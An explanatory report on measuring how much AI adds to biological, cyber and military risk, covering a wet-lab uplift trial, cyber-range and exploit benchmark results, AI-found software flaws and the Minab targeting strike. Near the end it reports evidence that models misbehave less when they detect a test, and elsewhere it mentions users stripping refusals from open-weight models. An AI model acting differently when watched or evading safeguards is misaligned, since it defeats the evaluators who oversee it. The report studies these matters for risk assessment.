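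A report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sounds more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says the institute found that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. That agrees with the computer trials, since writing a protocol is desk work. The institute also reported that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that such work would previously have been out of their reach. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with novices who don't use AI. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to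 be hard for beginners.

### How to read a null result

The main result of the Active Site trial was null, meaning it showed no statistically significant difference. That result is far too uncertain to prove that AI doesn't help.

A risk ratio is the success rate of the group with AI divided by the success rate of the group without it. For the core sequence it was 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site acknowledges that, with so few successes, one or two lucky people could change the result.

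How large would the trial have had to be? Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without AI and that AI doubles this to 12%. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference to be detected, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Its researchers used a one-sided test, which needs fewer people because it looks only for improvement, but even that would have required about 280 per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that the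 trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers had planned for a much wider gap between the groups. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a difference that large. A separate panel of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but they too overestimated how many novices would finish.

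The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies within the trial's interval. But they also expected AI to add 15 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the trial's numbers excludes that, giving an interval for the difference from about 10 points lower to about 7 points higher. So AI may have doubled the success rate, but it did not enable a quarter of the novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks. This second finding matters a good deal for estimating risk because it limits how many new people could do the work.

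The core sequence is also a demanding measure because a person must succeed at every part. If AI raises the chance of success at each of three independent tasks by a quarter, the chance of succeeding at all three nearly doubles (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). Modest help at each stage can therefore have a large effect on the chance of completing the sequence, but so few people complete it that a trial is least able to detect the effect there. This is a good reason to record intermediate steps, as Active Site did.

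METR published one trial team member's lessons from the work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks. That would be tolerable for a closed model, since the company could tighten its safeguards if a trial went badly, but it would not work for an open-weight model.

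Skilled staff were harder to find than money for the trial, which took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By comparison, the estimated cost was $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions. Companies can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but models often outscore experts on a new one within months. The METR post also warns that trials may underestimate what attackers could do with more practice or better tools, and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

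### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, may explain why AI helped so much on a screen and so little in the laboratory. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but the novice still has to do it properly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

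Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think people rely too much on this explanation. They place tacit knowledge on a spectrum, from manual techniques that a beginner can learn in days or weeks to the ability to diagnose undocumented failures, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that these are common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. The trial partly supports them, because cell culture was well within a novice's reach. But nearly all participants failed to complete the whole sequence, so being able to learn the individual skills quickly doesn't mean a novice can combine them.

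Another explanation is that the AI was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio after a joint analysis with RAND, reviews the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, problems a chatbot should be able to solve.

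In the original data, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which seemed to show that poor manual skill was the problem. But many had requested several sets of materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Of these 29, the only people who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

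The success rate for everyone else might have been lower even with the right choice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. But suppose a better model had guided all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had succeeded. The AI group would then have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. Better advice alone could therefore produce a large uplift on a task that showed none in 2025.

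Novices have trouble spotting bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

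Someone who lacks practical skill might also use a robotic laboratory. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and an automated laboratory ran them, cutting the cost of making a protein by 40%. But scientists chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. The laboratory also belonged to a company, whose staff could refuse a suspicious customer. Automation therefore somewhat weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but does not yet refute it.

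### Newer models and trained biologists

The trial's models are now more than a year old, and there are several reasons to think that current ones would help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. The second improvement matters a lot for novices, who write most of the poor questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

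In the summary of its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, did not cross its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. But it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

There is also evidence that AI's help is limited. The strongest agents of September 2026 still chose poorly when Reilly and colleagues asked them what experiment to do next. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that working scientists use AI heavily but find that it helps less in the laboratory. In the trial, Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and better models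 can't help with that. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that most evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen, while the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

The mid-2025 result probably underestimates what novices could do with the best models of late 2026, though nobody can say by how much without another trial. Active Site has committed to repeating the work, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing uplift trials with newer models as future work.

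The gap in testing is even larger for trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users because they already have the practical skills and can spot a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Anthropic's trials with biologists tested written protocols, and no public randomised trial seems to have tested trained biologists doing the laboratory work.

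A trial with experts would be hard to run, since they are expensive and differ widely in ability. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts would probably solve the problem of differing ability, but a trial that size could reliably detect only large effects. If half the experts succeeded without AI, a trial with 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 76%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% equally reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group.

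## Measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks

A test of hacking may need no volunteers, because a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself on a practice network where nobody gets hurt. By comparison, a laboratory trial with expert biologists could need hundreds of volunteers. Hacking tests are also far faster and cheaper than Active Site's trial of novices. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company in 2026, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

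It is fairly easy to find out what a model can do, but harder to find out how much it helps attackers. Attackers had fuzzers and other good tools long before chatbots, and a model adds very little if a fuzzer would have found the same flaw a week later. Defenders can use the same models, and a list of the flaws in a web browser is at least as useful to the browser's maker as to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore tells developers to also weigh the benefits to defenders.

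### Three kinds of uplift

A crude formula for the harm from one kind of attack over a year is:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's businesses, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. AI could increase it in three ways:

- Better odds per attack. If 3% of attempts succeed, the harm rises to $30 million.
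- More attacks. If attempts become so cheap that criminals make 5,000 a year, the harm rises to $100 million even though the odds stay at 2%.
- Harder targets. If one gang a year can now attempt an attack on a power company, with a 10% chance of doing $500 million of damage, that adds $50 million.

These effects can also multiply one another. With 5,000 attempts and 3% odds, the harm from ordinary attacks alone is $150 million.

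OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability mainly by whether a model can attack harder targets. A model reaches it if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Tests are best at measuring an attack's odds of success and the difficulty of its targets. They can't measure how many criminals will attempt attacks, which is where the clearest change has happened so far.

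### Capture-the-flag tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. In later AISI figures reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference too small to show which is better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored around 50%.

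AISI also estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months, or grows nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates are rough because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks. It also had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure how capable the model was.

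The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the former U.S. AI Safety Institute is now called, uses a harder test named ExploitBench. It gives the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has these scores from July:

| Model | ExploitBench | CAISI's capture-the-flag set |
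|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | 21% | 39% |

Mythos Preview looks no better than GPT-5.5 on the capture-the-flag set but is far ahead on ExploitBench. People who argued in the spring about whether Mythos Preview was a real leap were often looking at different tests. ExploitBench may soon stop separating the best models too, since the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

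*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's newest published cyber evaluation, done jointly with UK AISI, covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, full control of the program under attack, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. With only 41 flaws tested, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, but the gap is still large.

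All these scores compare models with other models or with the hours experts need. They rarely compare them with a competent criminal using ordinary tools, which is the baseline needed to measure marginal risk. The challenges also test skills one at a time, and each has a solution that somebody put there or already knows. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) similarly argues that fixed tests no longer show how the best models behave in realistic conditions.

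### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a practice network where the model must link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates industrial equipment.

Both contain a route that the designers planted. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", which has stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

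| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

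With only ten runs each, the small differences could easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 would appear more than a third of the time. The results on Zero Energy are much more reliable, because twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%.

AISI spent five months building the range and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI's staff test models for a living, and their forecast still failed quickly, which is a good reason to distrust older risk estimates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to treat any analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

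But the tests differed from real attacks in several ways, most of which made the attacker's job easier. Nobody was watching the Zero Energy network or responding to alarms. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. Because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

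Some omissions make tests understate what AI can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could on their own compromise some British companies' networks.

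Detection matters most because it can keep an attacker from trying again. An attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time, as early Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. A failed try on a practice network wastes only computing time, but on a real network it may set off an alarm and end the attack.

There is some evidence that models are weaker at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that the model scored 100% on single tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If an intrusion had to get past three independent detectors at that rate, only about 14% of attempts would succeed. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks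 on fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean anything from a well-configured network to one with every protection switched on and staff watching it.

### People working with AI

Evidence on how much AI helps human attackers is more limited in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person on Zero Energy, and there seems to be no hacking trial as large as the Active Site trial.

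*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student for almost a year as she tried hacking challenges with an AI tool, and compared her with 29 people who had attempted the same national challenge in Austria. The analysis suggests that the tool made it easier for her to get started by giving her an overview and some structure. But the student was one of the paper's two authors, and she had about six years' experience of running computer systems. Only 31% of the comparison group said they had no experience of using AI in their work, so the study did not compare people who used AI with people who didn't. It is useful as a description of how a beginner learns, but it can't provide a figure for uplift.

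On the defenders' side, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, had eight doctoral students repair flawed programs, each fixing some with AI and others without. The average repair took 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without. Half of the AI-assisted repairs passed all the security tests, compared with 44% of the others, a difference of one repair in sixteen. The students used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers ran this pilot to prepare for a study of 60 people. The pilot provides almost no evidence about how current models affect a professional's work.

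The lack of human trials matters less for cyberattacks than it would for biology. If a model can carry out a whole attack, the user's skill no longer limits the result, so testing the model alone gives a fair idea of what a beginner could achieve. The lack of trials matters more for skilled attackers, who could steer a model past the points where it gets stuck.

### Flaws in real software

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it restricted the model to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that they flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version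 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looks at how much of this was due to the model. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 monthly average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the partners were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

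Testing on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. After its maintainers had scanned the code with several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so Mythos Preview might add more elsewhere.

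Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means building a working attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The advance in finding flaws was less clear. The model's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save people a lot of checking.

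A count of flaws doesn't measure harm in any case. When the software's owner finds a flaw and fixes it, the risk falls.

### Attacks that have happened

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which took services offline or gave attackers a foothold in the victims' systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, by the agency's account, the weaknesses were not new and the AI tools let attackers do nothing they couldn't do with ordinary tools. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Most of the increase was in the formula's term for the number of attempts.

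Earlier cases include the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to help develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. This kind of uplift would be more worrying, but it does not yet seem common. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Sanabria (2026) had seen no increase in attacks on unknown flaws by mid-September. He suspects that criminals don't need unknown flaws because years-old ones still work on plenty of victims.

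These records compare one period with another and omit undetected attacks. Part of the rise may also be due to investigators learning to recognise AI's involvement. Attribution can be uncertain, as the best-known recent case shows. In late November an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified the tools, and the investigation is unfinished. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that pension and benefit payments continued and that there was no evidence that personal details had been stolen.

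### A broken signature scheme

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

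The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so a scheme that drops from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code Anthropic published works only on HAWK's smallest version, which it breaks in under four hours on a large server.

This is impressive evidence of uplift. The 60 hours and the two years are not directly comparable, because nobody has published how many hours the reviewers spent on HAWK, and they had other candidates to examine. Still, specialists missed the flaw, which shows that it was hard to find.

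The marginal harm from the AI-assisted discovery of a flaw in HAWK was nevertheless zero or negative. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, so there was nothing to attack. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Suppose there was a 10% chance that reviewers would have missed the flaw until HAWK was in wide use and, if they had, a 20% chance that attackers would have found it first and done $5 billion of damage. On those assumptions, the discovery avoided $100 million of expected harm at a cost of about $100,000.

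If HAWK had already been in wide use, the same ability could have been very harmful. If access to such a model had raised attackers' chance of finding the flaw first from 20% to 60%, the model would have added $2 billion of expected harm. These probabilities are invented, but such a model can either reduce or add to expected harm, depending on who looks for the flaw first and whether anyone relies on the system yet.

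### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation.

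We can estimate what the audits added by comparing them with a world in which nobody carried them out. The flaws would still have been there. If they had survived for ten more years, with a 1% chance each year that attackers would find them and use them on a mass scale, the chance of a disaster without the audits would have been about 10%.

The audits made the flaws public, which put every unpatched site at risk. If the chance of mass exploitation was 10% without the audits, they halved the risk if publication carried a 5% chance and doubled it if publication carried a 20% chance. Five days without a reported disaster make the lower figure only slightly more plausible, because some sites take months to install a fix and not every victim reports an attack. The total should also include the harm from restricting access to websites.

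That calculation leaves out attackers who can also use AI to audit PHP. If AI raises their chance of finding the flaws from 1% to 10% a year, the risk over ten years is about 65%, and fixing the flaws now is well worth even a 20% chance of trouble. So AI as a whole could have made PHP more dangerous even though these audits made it safer, and reporting only one of the two results would be misleading.

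### Who gains more?

Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders because models have improved most clearly at building working attacks. An attacker needs a working attack, but a defender can often fix a flaw without one. Attackers also need only one way in and can ignore a model's mistakes, while a defender who installs a bad fix may break their own system.

Restricting the best models gives defenders only a short head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper, with a full-length run on a cyber range costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agreed to build exploits in government tests, and users can remove any remaining refusals. The NCSC expects open-weight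 models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

Defenders also have advantages, since they can examine their own code and networks without hiding, and fixing a flaw removes it permanently. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Closed models also offer attackers less help than the tests suggest. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI didn't also monitor accounts, a patient attacker could still get enough help from the remaining 8.5%.

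Active defence could help even more. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, says its countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company sells the methods it tested, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Still, models that do well on an unmonitored network could plausibly do much worse on one designed to confuse them.

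For flaws that are already public, the outcome depends largely on patching time. A system is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day its owner installs the fix. With invented numbers:

| Situation | Working attack after | Fix installed after | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Only attackers speed up | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |
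| Both speed up | 1 day | 5 days | 4 days |
| Owner patches within hours | 1 day | 6 hours | No time |

Exposure nearly triples if only the attackers speed up, but if owners also cut the patching delay to five days, they are safer than they were before AI. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

Keeping up with security patches is difficult partly because AI also increases the number of fixes. Suppose an IT department can install 100 urgent patches a month and usually receives 80. If the number rises as much as Epoch AI's count did by May, the department will receive about 290 a month and fall steadily further behind. Finding flaws was once the slow part of security work, but testing and installing the fixes may now be slower. There is little evidence yet on how much AI speeds up testing and installation.

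The balance will therefore differ between organisations. A browser maker with early access to the best models and automatic updates probably benefits overall, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody can patch probably doesn't, because cheap, persistent attacks on known weaknesses have increased. The NCSC advises organisations to replace internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

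## Judging AI used inside defence and intelligence agencies

Governments can also add risk by using AI themselves, even if no criminal or terrorist uses the model. An agency might use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets or advise officials in a crisis, and a mistake in any of these tasks could kill people. The natural baseline is the agency's existing process, which relies mostly on people and also produces mistakes, so AI could instead reduce the risk.

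### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, and that the US hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

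The human part of the process had gone wrong years earlier. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Old data was a familiar problem, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years out of date.

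People disagree about how much AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the analysts, and suggests that AI could have caught the error by examining satellite images more closely or searching the internet. The Pentagon's inquiry is unpublished, but according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, it found that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show that AI decided by itself to attack a school.

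These accounts can all be true. People created the bad record, and AI may still have added risk by speeding up the work and giving staff false confidence. How much risk it added depends on whether the older process would have hit the school too. It might have, because it would have used the same database. But slower planners would probably have struck fewer sites on the first day, and someone might have had time to recheck the target.

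### Running the two processes side by side

Nobody can rerun the Minab strike without AI. But before an agency relies on a new system, it can put the same cases through both processes:

1. Define the task narrowly. "Supporting targeting" is too vague to test. "Deciding whether a building on the target list is still a military site" is specific enough, if the agency also states who will use the answer and how quickly they must act.
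2. Measure how often the existing process gets it wrong, and what each kind of error costs. Missed threats and delays count as well as wrongful strikes. Agencies may find this step embarrassing, since they may never have measured their own error rate.
3. Run the AI-assisted process on past or simulated cases. Some analysts should work with AI and others without it, under realistic time pressure and with only the information available at the time. Famous cases are a poor choice, because a model may have learned the outcome in training.
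4. Count new kinds of failure separately from average accuracy. These include hostile tampering, over-reliance on the machine and faster escalation in a crisis.

There are few suitable public tests. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only about 2% of AI benchmarking studies concern defence, and that most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. It calls for uplift studies of military tasks because single scores are hard to interpret. For example, Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without human analysts' score on the same images.

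Comparing strikes before and after AI was introduced gives only weak evidence of its effect. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI has already made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Policy changes contributed, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

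### When fewer errors do more harm

In an example with invented numbers, an agency checks 1,000 sites a year. An ordinary error is missing a real military site, and a severe error is marking a civilian building as a target. With AI, total errors fall from 101 to 63, but severe errors rise from 1 to 3.

| | Existing process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100 | 60 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 3 |
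| Total cost if a severe error is 10 times as bad | 110 | 90 |
| Total cost if it is 20 times as bad | 120 | 120 |
| Total cost if it is 100 times as bad | 200 | 360 |

The AI prevents 40 ordinary errors and adds 2 severe ones, so it is worth using only if a severe error is less than 20 times as bad as an ordinary one. Testing can't determine how much worse a severe error, such as bombing a school, is than an ordinary one. Somebody has to make that judgment, and it shouldn't be the company selling the software.

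Severe errors are also easy to miss. If the agency tried the AI on 200 ordinary cases, it would have a 55% chance of seeing no severe errors. It would need to put about 7,800 cases through both processes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1 to 3 per thousand. The agency could test fewer cases if it included many that resemble known disasters, such as buildings that have changed use, and then adjusted the results for how common such cases really are.

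Even a perfect comparison on the same cases would miss the effect of speed. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2% to 1%, but lets a force strike 1,000 targets in the time it once needed for 100, wrongful strikes rise from 2 to 10. The extra strikes may have military benefits, perhaps even a shorter war, but an agency that reports only the error rate leaves out the additional wrongful strikes.

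### Tampering, over-reliance and models that detect tests

Past cases contain little tampering aimed at AI, because until recently adversaries had no reason to try it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack the military systems built on them, partly because the models are publicly accessible. Testers therefore need a team that tries to fool the system, for example by disguising vehicles or planting false reports online.

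Over-reliance on a model can cancel the benefit of a second opinion. If two analysts each miss 10% of errors independently, both will miss only 1%. If both instead accept the answers of a model that misses 5%, the office will miss 5%. That is five times as many missed errors, even though the model misses fewer than either analyst alone. Testing the software by itself can't reveal this.

A model may also behave better in a test than in use, since there is evidence that models misbehave less when they detect a test. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites some evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, up from under 10% for its predecessor. An agency could reduce this problem by hiding test cases in ordinary work.

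### War games

Escalation is harder to test on past cases, so researchers use war games instead. There have been few nuclear crises, and nobody knows how they would have gone with different advice.

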